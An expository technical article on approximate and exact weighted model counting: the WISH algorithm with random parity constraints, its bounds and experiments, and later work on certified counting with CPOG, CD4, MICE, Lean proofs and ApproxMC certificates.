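Suppose a probabilistic model has two binary variables, and its four configurations have weights 8, 4, 2 and 1. The sum is 15. Someone who knows only the heaviest, second and fourth weights can still say a good deal about it. The third weight is at least as large as the fourth, so the sum is at least 8 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 14. For an upper bound, count the second weight as if it were as large as the first, and the third and fourth as if they were as large as the second. That gives 8 + 8 + 4 + 4 = 24. (Using all three known weights would give 17, but the cruder bound is easier to generalize.)

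With n binary variables, sort the 2ⁿ configurations from heaviest to lightest and write bᵢ for the weight at position 2ⁱ. The same reasoning places the sum between

b₀ + b₁ + 2b₂ + 4b₃ + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹bₙ and b₀ + b₀ + 2b₁ + 4b₂ + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹bₙ₋₁.

The upper bound is at most twice the lower one, however steeply the weights fall. For a model with 1,000 variables, 1,001 well-chosen weights therefore determine a sum of 10³⁰⁰ terms to within a factor of 2. Slicing the list by weight instead of by position would work less well, because the number of slices would grow with the range of the weights.

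The first of these weights, b₀, is that of the most probable explanation. The others are harder to find, because nobody can sort 10³⁰⁰ configurations to see which one is at position 2⁵⁰⁰.

### Thinning out the configurations

Ermon asks us to imagine a hall full of people who each raise a hand and toss a coin. Those who get tails put their hand down, and the rest toss again. The number of rounds until one hand is left is roughly log₂ of the number of people. Similarly, if we could toss i coins for each configuration and keep only those with all heads, about one in 2ⁱ would survive, and the heaviest survivor would probably be near position 2ⁱ in the ranking by weight.

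A random parity constraint does the tossing for all configurations at once. Toss a coin for each variable to decide whether it belongs to the constraint, and one more coin to decide whether the chosen variables must contain an even or an odd number of ones. In the four-weight example, let x₁x₂ = 00, 01, 10 and 11 have weights 8, 4, 2 and 1. There are eight equally likely constraints:

| Variables in the constraint | Surviving weights if even | Surviving weights if odd |
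|---|---|---|
| none | 8, 4, 2, 1 | none |
| x₁ | 8, 4 | 2, 1 |
| x₂ | 8, 2 | 4, 1 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 8, 1 | 4, 2 |

Each weight survives in four of the eight cases, so a constraint keeps half of the configurations on average. Each pair of weights survives together in two of the eight, as with two independent coin tosses. All four survive together in one of the eight, whereas with four independent tosses the chance would be one in sixteen. The tosses are therefore independent in pairs but not all together.

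Pairwise independence holds for any number of variables. Two different configurations differ in at least one variable, and the coin that decides whether this variable joins the constraint also decides whether the two configurations have the same parity. So knowing that one of them survived doesn't change the probability that the other did.

This is enough because the proof uses only the mean and variance of the number of survivors, and the variance depends only on pairs of configurations. Take the 2ⁱ⁺² heaviest configurations. After i constraints, 4 of them survive on average, with a variance below 4, so by Chebyshev's inequality the chance that none survives is at most 4/4² = 1/4. The heaviest survivor therefore weighs at least bᵢ₊₂ with probability at least 3/4. Among the 2ⁱ⁻² heaviest configurations, the average number of survivors is 1/4, so with probability at least 3/4 none of them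 survives and the heaviest survivor weighs at most bᵢ₋₂. A single run may well fall outside this range, but the median of many runs does so only if about half of them fall outside it on the same side.

WISH consists of these steps:

1. For each i from 0 to n, add i random parity constraints and find the heaviest configuration that satisfies them all. If there is none, record a weight of 0.
2. Repeat this T times with fresh constraints, and let Mᵢ be the median of the recorded weights.
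3. Return M₀ + M₁ + 2M₂ + 4M₃ + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹Mₙ.

For the four weights, M₀ is 8. With one constraint, the heaviest surviving weight is 8 in half of the cases, so over many runs the median is 8 or 4 with about equal chance. With two constraints, the heaviest surviving weight is at least 4 with probability 7/16 and at least 2 with probability 37/64, so the median converges to 2. The estimate is therefore 8 + 4 + 4 = 16 or 8 + 8 + 4 = 20, while the true sum is 15.

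### What the theorem promises

Ermon and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the result is within a factor of 16 of the true sum. The factor arises because each median may be off by up to two positions in either direction. The number of optimization problems grows as n log n · log(1/δ). The problems are independent, so a cluster can solve them in parallel.

The constants matter too. For n = 100 and δ = 0.01, the paper's formula requires about 5,000 repetitions for each number of constraints, or half a million optimization problems in total. This is pessimistic because the proof uses a success probability of 5/9, while the argument above gives 3/4. With 3/4, about 80 repetitions for each number are enough, or 8,000 problems in total.

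A factor of 16 is also rather coarse. The ratio of two sums that are each off by up to a factor of 16 can be off by a factor of 256, so the basic guarantee cannot distinguish a probability of 0.1 from one of 0.01, which was Ermon's own example of a fatal error. Treating ℓ independent copies of the model as one large problem tightens the guarantee. The partition function of the large problem is the original one raised to the power ℓ, so taking the ℓ-th root of the estimate shrinks the factor to 16^(1/ℓ). WISH can therefore provide an (ε, δ) guarantee for any ε. But getting a single sum to within 10% takes 30 copies, which turns 100 variables into 3,000, and the solver has to find optimal configurations of this much larger problem.

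### If the optimizer stops early

The theorem assumes that the solver always finds the heaviest surviving configuration. A solver that runs out of time returns a lighter one or none, which can only lower the estimate. With probability at least 1 − δ, the result divided by 16 is still a lower bound on the partition function, but it may be far too low, and the output doesn't show by how much.

An upper bound requires a proof of optimality, which shows that no heavier configuration satisfies the parity constraints. A partial proof also helps. Ermon, Gomes and colleagues (2013) note in *Optimization With Parity Constraints* that if the weights found are replaced with upper bounds on the optimal weights, 16 times the resulting estimate is an upper bound on the partition function with high probability. If every solution is within a factor L of the optimum, the estimate is within a factor 16L of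 the true value.

They therefore wrote the constrained problems as integer programs, whose linear relaxations give an upper bound almost immediately and a tighter one as the search continues. The solver in the original experiments, toulbar2, gave an upper bound only after proving its solution to every problem optimal. It can now bound solutions without such a proof, so runs that time out could perhaps contribute upper bounds as well.

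An outsider could check a finished estimate only if the sender supplied a proof of optimality, or at least a checkable bound, for each of the thousands of optimization problems. The outsider would also have to trust that the constraints were random. A sender who picked constraints that removed the heavy configurations could give a valid proof for every optimum and still report a sum that is far too small. ApproxMC, which applies hashing to unweighted counting, has the same problem.

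### Experiments

The main test problems were Ising models, which physicists use to describe magnets. Each variable represents a particle that points up or down, and each interaction makes two particles more likely to agree or to disagree. In the first experiment, Ermon and colleagues let every pair interact, with 10 to 60 variables. Brute force could give exact answers only up to about 25 variables, and in that range the WISH estimates were indistinguishable from them on the plot. On a cluster with 642 cores, the solver found a provably optimal solution to every optimization problem within eight hours, so the theorem applied in full to sums of up to 2⁶⁰ terms. Beyond 25 variables, the competing methods fell well outside the interval that WISH guaranteed. These methods were mean field, belief propagation (which passes messages between neighbouring variables and has no guarantee) and its tree-reweighted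 version, which gives an upper bound. The comparison did not include Gibbs sampling, which does not yield the partition function directly. The paper uses it only to train neural networks and draw samples from them.

The second experiment used 10 × 10 grids and a 15-minute limit, so the guarantee covered only the lower bound. WISH was often the most accurate method. It did slightly worse at medium interaction strengths, where the terms with about n/2 constraints contribute most to the sum and are the hardest to compute. The integer programs in *Optimization With Parity Constraints* later gave lower bounds very close to the true values on 10 × 10 and 15 × 15 grids. When the interactions were strong, the programs' upper bounds were much tighter than those of tree-reweighted belief propagation.

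Counting the valid completed Sudoku grids, of which there are 6.671 × 10²¹, was a harder test for the rival methods. With the first block fixed, a satisfiability solver found a grid in 60% of attempts after 52 random constraints were added and in 45% after 53. From this, Ermon and colleagues put the lower bound at 2⁵² × 9!, or about 1.6 × 10²¹ grids. Mean field and belief propagation gave estimates far below one.

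The last experiment is less conclusive. Ermon and colleagues trained three small generative neural networks on handwritten digits and ranked them by how probable each made the data, a calculation that requires the partition function. The average log-likelihoods from WISH were −41.70, −40.35 and −40.01. This order matched how realistic the generated digits looked, whereas mean field gave the reverse order. The ranking is plausible, but the theorem does not guarantee it, because the solver timed out on some problems and the differences between the WISH scores are smaller than the natural logarithm of 16 (2.8).

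### How hard the constrained problems are

Parity constraints can turn a trivial problem into a hard one. If the variables don't interact, the most probable explanation sets each variable to its likelier value. With parity constraints, the problem includes, as a special case, decoding an error-correcting code, which means finding the smallest set of flipped bits that explains why a received message fails its parity checks. Ermon and colleagues use this connection to show that maximizing the logarithm of the weight under parity constraints is NP-hard, even to within a constant factor.

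The solver CPLEX had this difficulty on a 10 × 10 grid, where it found no solution within ten minutes when there were more than 15 constraints. Rewriting the constraints by Gaussian elimination shortened them without changing the set of survivors, and considerably improved both of CPLEX's bounds.

Much of the trouble comes from the length of the constraints. Each contains half of the variables on average, and a solver can draw a conclusion from a constraint on k variables only after it has fixed k − 1 of them. Zhao, Chaturapruek and colleagues (2015), in *Closing the Gap Between Short and Long XORs for Model Counting*, add that parity constraints are fundamentally difficult for resolution, the proof system behind satisfiability solvers. Some contradictory sets of them have only exponentially long resolution proofs, which is a problem for anyone who wants the solver to write its proofs down.

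Short constraints still halve the number of configurations on average, because a fair coin flip decides whether each constraint requires even or odd parity. The lower bound therefore remains valid, but pairwise independence fails. If each constraint contains 4 of 100 variables, two configurations that differ in one variable have the same parity 96% of the time, so similar configurations tend to be kept or eliminated together.

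Zhao and colleagues worked out how long the constraints must be for unweighted counting. When the number of constraints is proportional to n, a length proportional to log n is both sufficient and necessary for a constant-factor guarantee. Much shorter constraints fail because the solutions may differ in only some of the variables, and a constraint that contains none of those variables keeps either all the solutions or none. If the theorem's formulas already hold for 1,000 variables and 500 constraints, the required length is between about 12 and 60 variables, instead of the usual 500. With fewer constraints, the known sufficient length is greater.

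Even constraints of sufficient length can produce formulas that modern solvers cannot handle. Zhao and colleagues therefore also derive bounds that hold for any length but loosen as the constraints get shorter. Their lower bound on the number of solutions is 2ᵐ times the probability that at least one solution survives m constraints. In the Sudoku experiment, the 45% success rate with 53 constraints gives a lower bound of about 1.5 × 10²¹ grids before allowing for sampling error, which is slightly less than Ermon and colleagues had claimed.

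Constraints need not use parity. According to Ermon, parity is statistically the best choice, but in tests the solver ran ten to a hundred times faster with constraints built from "tribes" functions, and usually gave similar lower bounds. A tribes function is true when all the conditions in at least one small group hold.

### Random projections and mean field

The same constraints can improve mean field, the variational method that treats the variables as independent. In *Tight Variational Bounds via Random Projections and I-Projections*, Hsu, Achim and Ermon (2015) first restrict the probabilistic model to the configurations that satisfy m random parity constraints, a step they call a random projection. They then apply mean field to the restricted model and multiply the result by 2ᵐ.

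This works because the family of independent distributions includes distributions that put all their probability on one configuration. The best mean-field bound is therefore at least as large as the weight of the heaviest surviving configuration, so the reasoning behind WISH still applies. For some m, the median over enough repetitions lies between Z/(32(n + 1)) and 4Z with high probability, where Z is the partition function. For 100 variables, the lower end is Z/3,232. This guarantee is much weaker than a factor of 16, but ordinary mean field has no limit on its error.

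Again, only the global optimum of the mean-field problem is certain to reach the lower end of this range, and Hsu and colleagues state that their algorithm, which improves one variable at a time, cannot certify that it has found the global optimum. The upper end holds for any solution, so the method always gives a probabilistic lower bound on Z.

On large Ising grids, these lower bounds were hundreds of orders of magnitude better than those of mean field. Hsu and colleagues ran only five trials for each m, though the theorem would require thousands. This hardly affects the lower bound, because they took the best result over m from 0 to 20, and by Markov's inequality, dividing that result by 30 gives a lower bound that holds with 99% confidence.

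### Later work

Ding, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Efficient Discrete Integration via Adaptive Quantile Queries*, reduce the number of optimization problems. If b₁₀ and b₂₀ are nearly equal, for example, the weights between them must be nearly equal too, so there is no need to estimate them. Their algorithm, AdaWISH, skipped about half of the queries on Ising models and a median of 81.5% on problems from inference competitions. Ding and colleagues also prove that any method restricted to querying the bᵢ needs a number of queries proportional to n in the worst case, so on some problems skipping queries cannot help much.

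They kept the guarantee in only one experiment, where their settings for AdaWISH gave a guaranteed accuracy of only a factor of about 10⁸, although the estimates were visually identical to the exact values wherever those were available. They gave up the guarantee on larger problems, calling it "extremely expensive to obtain". On grids with strong interactions, the estimates without a guarantee were off by a factor of about 6, compared with a million for belief propagation.

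Another approach avoids optimization by turning a weighted sum into an ordinary count in a larger problem. To represent a weight of 3/4, for example, one adds two binary variables and counts three of their four settings. Earlier work could do this only for fractions whose denominator is a power of 2. Dudek, Fried and Meel (2020) removed this restriction in *Taming Discrete Integration via the Boon of Dimensionality*. To their knowledge, they were also the first to compute estimates with provable guarantees for a set of benchmarks from neural network verification.

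WISH did poorly in an independent comparison. *Partition Function Estimation* (Agrawal, Pote and Meel, 2021) compared 18 methods on 672 problems, with a limit of 10,000 seconds each, and counted an answer as correct if it was within a factor of 32. WISH solved 9 problems. Ace, which computes the exact value by compiling the problem into an arithmetic circuit, solved 611, and a variant of belief propagation without any guarantee solved 575. The comparison somewhat favours exact methods, because the reference values came from Ace or another exact method whenever one of them finished. But this can hardly explain such a large gap, and WISH's poor result is consistent with the difficulty of the constrained problems it must solve.

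Agrawal and colleagues also found that for every problem, at least one method came within a factor of 32 of the correct answer in under 20 seconds. But a user who doesn't already know the answer can't tell which method that was unless an exact method has finished.

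## Exact probabilities with a checkable proof

Exact inference finishes more often than its worst-case hardness suggests, as Ace's success in the comparison by Agrawal and colleagues shows. But a bug in a compiler like Ace could change the answer without anyone noticing, so some newer compilers come with tools that prove the result correct. The proofs concern solution counting (called model counting in the literature), which means counting the assignments that satisfy a logical formula, so the network must first be translated into one.

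### A network as a weighted count

The sprinkler network contains six chance events, which we can treat as six independent coin tosses:

| Variable | Meaning when true | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| r | it rains | 0.2 |
| a | the sprinkler runs if it rains | 0.01 |
| b | the sprinkler runs if it is dry | 0.4 |
| c | rain and sprinkler together wet the grass | 0.99 |
| d | the sprinkler alone wets the grass | 0.9 |
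| e | rain alone wets the grass | 0.8 |

Some tosses turn out not to matter. On a rainy day, for example, b has no effect. The grass is wet exactly when these four clauses hold:

- not r, or not a, or c
- not r, or a, or e
- r or b
- r or d

The first two clauses deal with rainy days. The other two require that on a dry day the sprinkler runs and wets the grass. The weight of an assignment is the product of the probabilities of its six outcomes. Of the 64 assignments, 24 satisfy the formula, and their weights add up to 0.44838, which is the probability of wet grass from the original table.

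Bryant, Nawrocki and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Knowledge Compilation with Application to Formally Verified Model Counting*, write this sum for a formula φ as

R(φ, w) = Σ (over assignments α that satisfy φ) Π (over literals ℓ in α) w(ℓ),

where a literal is a variable or its negation and w(not x) = 1 − w(x). If every weight is 1/2, the result is the fraction of assignments that satisfy the formula, here 3/8, and multiplying by 64 gives the plain count of 24. If the two weights of a variable don't add up to 1, one can divide both by their sum and multiply the final result by it.

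### Compiling the formula into a graph

Knowledge compilation avoids listing the solutions one by one. It rewrites the formula as a graph of "and" and "or" nodes from which the sum follows in one upward pass. Bryant and colleagues use a general form of such graphs, the partitioned-operation graph (POG), which has two restrictions. An "and" node, or product, may only join parts that have no variable in common. An "or" node, or sum, may only join cases that cannot both be true. The values then follow simple rules:

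- R(A and B) = R(A) × R(B)
- R(A or B) = R(A) + R(B)
- R(not A) = 1 − R(A)

Without the restrictions, the rules can give wrong values. Applied to "b or d", the second rule would give 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3, because it counts the assignments with both b and d twice. Splitting the formula into "b" and "(not b) and d" gives the correct value, 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.94.

For wet grass, the graph has six nodes:

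1. a and c: 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099
2. not a and e: 0.99 × 0.8 = 0.792
3. node 1 or node 2: 0.0099 + 0.792 = 0.8019
4. r and node 3: 0.2 × 0.8019 = 0.16038
5. not r and b and d: 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.288
6. node 4 or node 5: 0.16038 + 0.288 = 0.44838

Node 4 gives the probability of rain and wet grass together. Dividing it by the value of node 6 gives 0.358, the probability of rain given wet grass. Variables that a branch doesn't mention, such as b in node 4, need no correction because their two weights add up to 1. The graph doesn't depend on the weights, so it still works if the probabilities are revised.

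The compiler D4 builds such a graph from the top down. It picks a variable and treats its two values as separate cases, which creates a sum. When the remaining clauses fall into groups that share no variables, it compiles each group separately and joins the results with a product. If it meets the same remaining clauses again, it reuses the existing node. Without this reuse, the median graph in the competition problems that Bryant and colleagues studied would have been about 12 times as large, and one graph would have been more than 50,000 times as large.

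### Proving that the graph matches the formula

A graph can obey both restrictions and still represent the wrong formula. *Certifying Top-Down Decision-DNNF Compilers* (Capelli, Lagniez and Marquis, 2021) notes that checking for this without additional information is coNP-complete. A formula without solutions matches the graph whose only node is "false", so a fast general check would also quickly recognize formulas without solutions.

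The CPOG framework of Bryant and colleagues therefore adds a proof. D4 produces the graph, a separate proof generator writes a three-part certificate, and a checker accepts or rejects it. Neither D4 nor the proof generator needs to be trusted.

The first part declares the nodes, giving each one a new variable and a few clauses that define it. The checker tracks the variables below each node and rejects any product whose parts share a variable. Every sum comes with a hint showing that its two cases exclude each other. For node 3, the hint would show that node 1 requires a and node 2 requires not a.

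The second part proves that every solution of the formula makes the top node of the graph true. It adds clauses that follow from earlier ones until it reaches a clause that consists of the top node alone. The third part proves the converse by deleting the original clauses one at a time until only the graph is left, showing each time that the remaining clauses still imply the deleted one.

All these steps use reverse unit propagation. The checker assumes that the clause is false and follows the forced consequences until it reaches a contradiction. The certificate gives the order in which to follow them, so the checker never has to search. To delete "r or b", for example, it assumes that r and b are both false. Node 4 requires r and node 5 requires b, so both nodes are false, and therefore node 6 is false too. This contradicts the second part of the certificate, which established that node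 6 is true.

A partial certificate can still be useful. If only the third part succeeds, every solution of the graph is a solution of the formula, but the graph may be missing some of the formula's solutions. The graph's weighted sum is then a proven lower bound on the formula's weighted sum.

Bryant and colleagues wrote one version of the checker in Lean 4, a programming language in which one can also prove theorems about programs. They proved that if this checker accepts a certificate, the formula and the graph are equivalent, and that the upward pass computes the weighted sum correctly. Through this work, they discovered that their original rules would have allowed a certificate for a wrong result, because the hint for a sum could cite clauses of the input formula. The hint may now cite only the clauses that define nodes.

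The trusted base includes Lean's core and compiler, and its fast but unverified routines for arrays and large numbers. The code that reads the input file is also unverified, but the checker can print the formula it has read for a user to compare with the original.

### Results on competition problems

Bryant and colleagues tested the tools on the 180 distinct formulas in the public problem sets of the 2022 Model Counting Competition. D4 compiled 123 of them into graphs within 4,000 seconds each. With up to 10,000 seconds for the proof, the check and the count, the tools fully verified 111 of the 123 graphs. For seven more, they proved only that every solution of the graph is a solution of the formula, and for the other five they proved nothing. The failures were mostly on the largest graphs.

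These runs used a faster checker written in C, which has no correctness proof. Bryant and colleagues timed the Lean checker on 90 of the smaller problems. On those that took the C checker at least 0.1 seconds, the Lean checker typically took 3.5 times as long, and never more than 4.4 times. The ratio did not grow with the size of the proof, so using a formally verified checker adds fairly little time here. Producing the proof adds more. Generating and checking it took a median of 12.5 times as long as the compilation, and 177 times as long in the worst case.

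There are two ways to prove that every solution of the formula satisfies the graph. The structural method proves this node by node. Proving one lemma for each shared node, instead of repeating the argument wherever the node is used, made these proofs about eight times smaller in the median. The monolithic method uses a satisfiability solver to show that the formula can't be true while the top node is false. It tends to be slower on graphs with a lot of sharing, but it doesn't depend on how the compiler produced the graph.

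That independence is useful when D4 simplifies the formula before compiling it, because the graph no longer follows the original formula's structure. The structural method failed on every preprocessed problem. With the monolithic method and a limit of 1,000 seconds, 82 of the 90 smaller problems finished with preprocessing and 81 without. Preprocessing hardly helped, but unlike most of SCIP's certificates, these covered the preprocessing step and applied to the original formula.

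### CD4, MICE and a step that loses solutions

Before CPOG, *Knowledge compilation languages as proof systems* (2019) proposed using annotated graphs as proofs for solution counting and observed that most exact counters already produce such graphs implicitly. Capelli and colleagues implemented a version of this idea in CD4, a modified D4 that annotates the graph with information about the search and lists the clauses the solver learned. The checker must confirm, among other things, that the formula implies the learned clauses and that each dead end in the graph contradicts either the formula or a learned clause.

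MICE, by Fichte, Hecher and Roland (2022), derives the count line by line. In *On Proof Systems for #QBF* (2026), which extends MICE to formulas with quantifiers, each line consists of a formula, a partial solution and the number of ways to complete that solution. In the wet grass example, one line might give 8 ways to complete the assignment if r and a are true, and another might give 8 if r is true and a is false. A later line would add these to get 16 for r true.

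| | CPOG | CD4 | MICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it proves | graph matches formula | graph matches formula | unweighted count |
| Handles preprocessing | yes | no | no |
| Argument for soundness | proof in Lean | informal | informal |
| Median speed where both finished | – | 7.8 times as fast as CPOG | 7.7 times as slow as CPOG |

MICE is slow largely because it cannot reuse results for shared parts of the graph. CD4 is the fastest of the three, but its checks had a flaw. With a limit of 1,000 seconds, CD4 completed 26 problems that CPOG did not, while CPOG completed only two that CD4 did not.

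CD4 used DRAT-trim to check that the formula implies the learned clauses. DRAT-trim is a standard checker for proofs that a formula has no solution, and it accepts some clauses that remove solutions, provided that a formula with solutions keeps at least one. Capelli and colleagues had assumed instead that every accepted clause follows logically from the earlier ones. Removing solutions is harmless if the only question is whether one exists, but it can make a count wrong.

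Bryant and colleagues give an example with three variables. The formula "x₁ or x₃" has six solutions, because three of the four combinations of x₁ and x₃ satisfy it and x₂ is free. Adding the clause "x₂ or not x₃" leaves only four. DRAT-trim accepts this clause because any solution that violates it can be repaired by setting x₂ to true. A faulty or malicious compiler could therefore

1. receive the formula "x₁ or x₃",
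2. compile a graph for the formula with the extra clause, and
3. list the extra clause among the learned ones.

DRAT-trim would accept the clause, the remaining checks would pass, and the user would receive a certified count of 4 instead of 6. Bryant and colleagues confirmed this with the actual compiler and checker.

The error can be much larger for probabilities. If x₁ and x₂ are each true with probability 0.01 and x₃ with probability 0.99, the formula holds with probability 0.9901, but the faulty graph gives 0.01.

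The fix is to restrict DRAT-trim to reverse unit propagation, which never removes a solution. Bryant and colleagues added an option for this, but point out that even the corrected CD4 has no proof of soundness.

### From a checked count to a theorem

Fichte and Szeider (2026), in *count-catcher*, found that the C checker for CPOG reported a wrong count on 7 of 91 certificates. In one case it gave 8,281,581,627,129,036,755 instead of 8,281,581,627,129,350,099. The program stores numbers in blocks of nine decimal digits. When simplifying a fraction, it divided by the largest power of 2 or 5 that divided the last block, even if that power did not divide the whole number, and discarded the remainder. Changing one line fixed this. The first 13 digits in the example are correct, so the error would not matter for a probability rounded to three places. The bug affected the checker's arithmetic, not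 its comparison of the graph with the formula.

The Lean checker gave the right count every time, but its archived version depended on two unproved lemmas. Fichte and Szeider removed this dependency with direct proofs.

Bryant and colleagues ran D4 thousands of times and never found an incorrect result. The known faults were all on the checking side, in CD4's use of DRAT-trim, the first rules for CPOG and the C checker's arithmetic. This is too little evidence to call D4 bug-free, but it is a good reason to formally verify the checker, since small programs that look simple had errors that their authors missed.

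Fichte and Szeider's tool turns a CPOG certificate into a Lean theorem stating that a formula has exactly N solutions. It also replaces the deletion steps with a direct check that the graph implies each clause of the formula. A literal implies any clause that contains it, a product implies a clause if at least one of its parts does, and a sum implies a clause if both of its cases do. In the wet-grass graph, node 4 contains r and node 5 contains b, so node 6 implies "r or b". The tool tests 63 clauses at once by storing the answers as bits of a machine word. Its checks took about a quarter as long as those of CPOG's Lean checker. It turned 96 of the 180 competition formulas into theorems, or 104 when given more time to generate proofs.

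A Lean theorem about a count can be a step in a larger proof. Fichte and Szeider used 737 certified counts to prove that there are exactly 108,776,032,459,082,956,800 Latin squares of order 8, which are 8 × 8 grids with each of eight symbols once in every row and column. They also proved an encoding lemma showing that the formula's solutions correspond one to one to the objects being counted. The tool doesn't handle weights yet, so it cannot certify the probability of wet grass.

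Bryant, Tan and Heule (2025), in *Certifying Projected Knowledge Compilation*, also extended CPOG for projected counting, which counts solutions that agree on a chosen set of variables only once. This helps when an encoding introduces auxiliary variables that could otherwise inflate the count. Their verified checker guarantees that the graph and the formula agree on the chosen variables, but according to Fichte and Szeider, it doesn't guarantee that a count computed from the graph is correct.

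### Proof size and the encoding

Certificates for exact sums can be very large. Some files in Bryant and colleagues' experiments exceeded 150 gigabytes, and one graph would have needed 2.8 billion clauses, more than their numbering scheme allowed. The median certificate had only 2.3 times as many clauses as the definition of the graph alone. The certificates for the Latin squares take up 7.9 terabytes, even though Fichte and Szeider left out the deletion steps, which typically halves the size. Lean took 90 hours to process them.

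For now, the main obstacle is generating certificates rather than checking them. Fichte and Szeider used D4 to compile 123 competition formulas. Certificate generation failed for 26 of these, and checking failed for only one. They suggest that the counter could write its proof during the search, as satisfiability solvers already do. A better proof system can also help. Beyersdorff, Fichte and colleagues (2026) showed that CPOG can simulate MICE efficiently and that some formulas have exponentially shorter proofs in CPOG than in MICE. But changing the proof format cannot make the compiled graph smaller when the graph is too large.

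As with integer programs, the certificate doesn't cover the encoding. Suppose the program that translates the sprinkler network leaves out the clause "r or b". The formula then allows the grass to be wet on a dry day when the sprinkler is off. The weighted sum rises from 0.448 to 0.880, and the probability of rain given wet grass falls from 0.358 to 0.182. The checker would still accept a correct graph for this formula. An encoding lemma for Bayesian networks would catch the mistake, because the solutions would no longer match the network's tables.

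A lemma cannot establish whether the numbers in the tables are right. If the sprinkler runs on 4% of dry days, not the 40% in the table, the probability of rain given wet grass is 0.848, but the certificate for the graph is the same for either number.

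## Checking a single run of a randomized algorithm

A certificate for an exact count proves that the count is correct. Approximate counters can often handle larger formulas, but they draw random constraints, and an unlucky draw can make a correctly executed run return a badly wrong number. The record of such a run looks like that of any other, so it isn't obvious what a certificate for a single run could prove.

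### The unlucky run

A Monte Carlo algorithm always finishes within its time bound but returns the correct answer only with some probability, say at least 3/4. McConnell and colleagues argue that such algorithms are hard to certify deterministically. Suppose one also produced certificates that a deterministic checker could verify quickly. We could run it, check the certificate, and start again whenever the check failed. This would take at most 4/3 runs on average, and the final answer would always be right, so chance would affect only the running time. For approximate counting, that would remove the δ from the (ε, δ) guarantee, and the known ways of doing so take far more computation than the randomized algorithms.

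For Monte Carlo algorithms, McConnell and colleagues suggest either proving the program correct, which may be feasible because such programs are often simple, or letting the checker use random numbers too. Rūsiņš Freivalds published a randomized checker for matrix multiplication in 1977. To test whether a matrix C is the product of A and B, with all arithmetic modulo 2, it picks a random vector x of zeros and ones and compares A(Bx) with Cx. For n × n matrices this takes about n² steps, fewer than any known way of multiplying them. If C is wrong, the two results differ with probability at least 1/2, so a check with 20 random vectors misses an error with probability at most one in a million.

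A matrix product has only one correct value, but an approximate counter may return 150 in one run and 200 in the next, with both answers inside the tolerance. This variation also rules out the general construction that McConnell and colleagues give for randomized programs, because its checker reruns the program several times and accepts an answer that most of the runs return.

Meel, Chakraborty and Akshay (2023) write in *Auditable Algorithms for Approximate Model Counting* that it is "not possible to provide a meaningful certificate of correctness" for a single run of a randomized algorithm. They instead study approximate counting without randomness.

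### Counting without chance

The starting point is a deterministic algorithm by Stockmeyer. It uses hash functions, each of which divides the assignments into 2ᵐ cells, much as m parity constraints do. For each m, the algorithm checks whether there are m hash functions such that every solution is alone in its cell under at least one of them.

If such functions exist, the formula has at most m · 2ᵐ solutions, because we can identify each solution by a function and a cell. Conversely, they always exist if the formula has at most 2ᵐ⁻² solutions. If the answer is "no" up to m = 9 and "yes" at m = 10, the formula has more than 128 solutions and at most 10,240. Applying the method to log n independent copies of the formula, where n is the number of variables, reduces the error to a factor of 16 in either direction.

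Stockmeyer's algorithm has to decide whether functions exist such that a condition holds for all solutions, whereas a satisfiability solver decides only whether something exists. Questions with this added "for all" condition form the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, and most complexity theorists believe that they are harder than NP. The algorithm therefore assumes an oracle, a hypothetical device that answers any such question in one step.

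The checker, which Meel and colleagues call an auditor, can confirm the "yes" at m = 10 fairly easily. The counter supplies the ten functions, and an ordinary satisfiability solver can check that every solution is alone under at least one of them. Confirming the "no" at m = 9 means showing that every choice of functions fails, which also requires the second-level oracle. For a formula with n variables, the number of variables in the auditor's question grows as n² log² n, which is about 100 million when n = 1,000.

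Meel and colleagues make the question smaller by relying on a second "yes" answer instead of a "no". Their final algorithm also looks for m + 1 functions such that every cell contains a solution under at least one of them. Each solution can fill at most m + 1 cells, so there are at least 2ᵐ/(m + 1) solutions. The auditor now confirms an upper and a lower bound, and checks that the two values of m differ by at most 7. The number of variables grows only as n log n, which puts it in the tens of thousands for the same formula. But the counter needs an oracle for the third level of the hierarchy, while the auditor still needs one for the second.

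(They also describe an intermediate algorithm whose audit takes a number of variables proportional to n². The constant spoils the improvement. The algorithm works with cells of 1,024n to 16,384n solutions, so the audit needs about 17,400n² variables, which is more than Stockmeyer's version needs for any formula of realistic size.)

The advantage of this kind of certificate is that it involves no δ and no random bits that anyone has to trust. But a checker should be simpler than the solver, and this auditor needs an oracle that nobody has. A solver for formulas with quantifiers could replace the oracle, but it would be a complicated program whose answers need their own certificates. According to *Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2024), none of this work has led to a practical implementation.

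### A theorem about the algorithm, a record of the run

Tan, Meel and colleagues keep the randomness and accept that a run may be unlucky. They certify that the run correctly followed an algorithm for which unlucky runs are provably rare.

The algorithm is ApproxMC, a leading approximate counter. For a formula with n variables, it works as follows:

1. Look for solutions until their number reaches a fixed threshold. If the formula has fewer, return the exact count.
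2. Otherwise, draw n − 1 random parity constraints. Find the smallest m for which fewer solutions than the threshold satisfy the first m constraints.
3. Count these survivors exactly and multiply their number by 2ᵐ.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with fresh constraints, and return the median of the results.

The same procedure works for projected counting, in which case the constraints use only the chosen variables.

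The threshold is 9.84 · (1 + ε/(1 + ε)) · (1 + 1/ε)². For the default ε of 0.8 this is about 72, and the implementation uses 73. For ε = 0.1 it is about 1,300. That is a moderate increase for the added accuracy compared with WISH, which needs 30 copies of the problem to get within 10%. However, ApproxMC doesn't handle weights directly.

A single round misses the allowed range with probability at most 0.36. In the proof, this number is the sum of bounds on four bad events, such as too few solutions surviving at a particular m. With δ = 0.2, ApproxMC runs nine rounds. The median can be wrong only if at least five of them fail, which has a probability of at most 0.19. With seven rounds, the bound would be 0.22, which exceeds δ.

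Tan and colleagues proved the (ε, δ) guarantee in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that checks every step of a formal proof. They had to do this only once. For each run, a modified counter called ApproxMCCert writes a certificate, and a checker called CertCheck accepts or rejects it. Both programs read the same random bits from a trusted source, so they use the same parity constraints.

### Three conditions

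For each round, the certificate gives the value of m and two lists of solutions. CertCheck confirms three conditions:

1. The number m lies between 1 and n − 1.
2. With the first m − 1 constraints, the number of remaining solutions still reaches the threshold. A list of that many different solutions proves this.
3. With m constraints, the number is below the threshold. The certificate lists all the survivors, and CertCheck needs a proof that the formula has no solutions once these are excluded. (It skips this condition if m has reached its maximum.)

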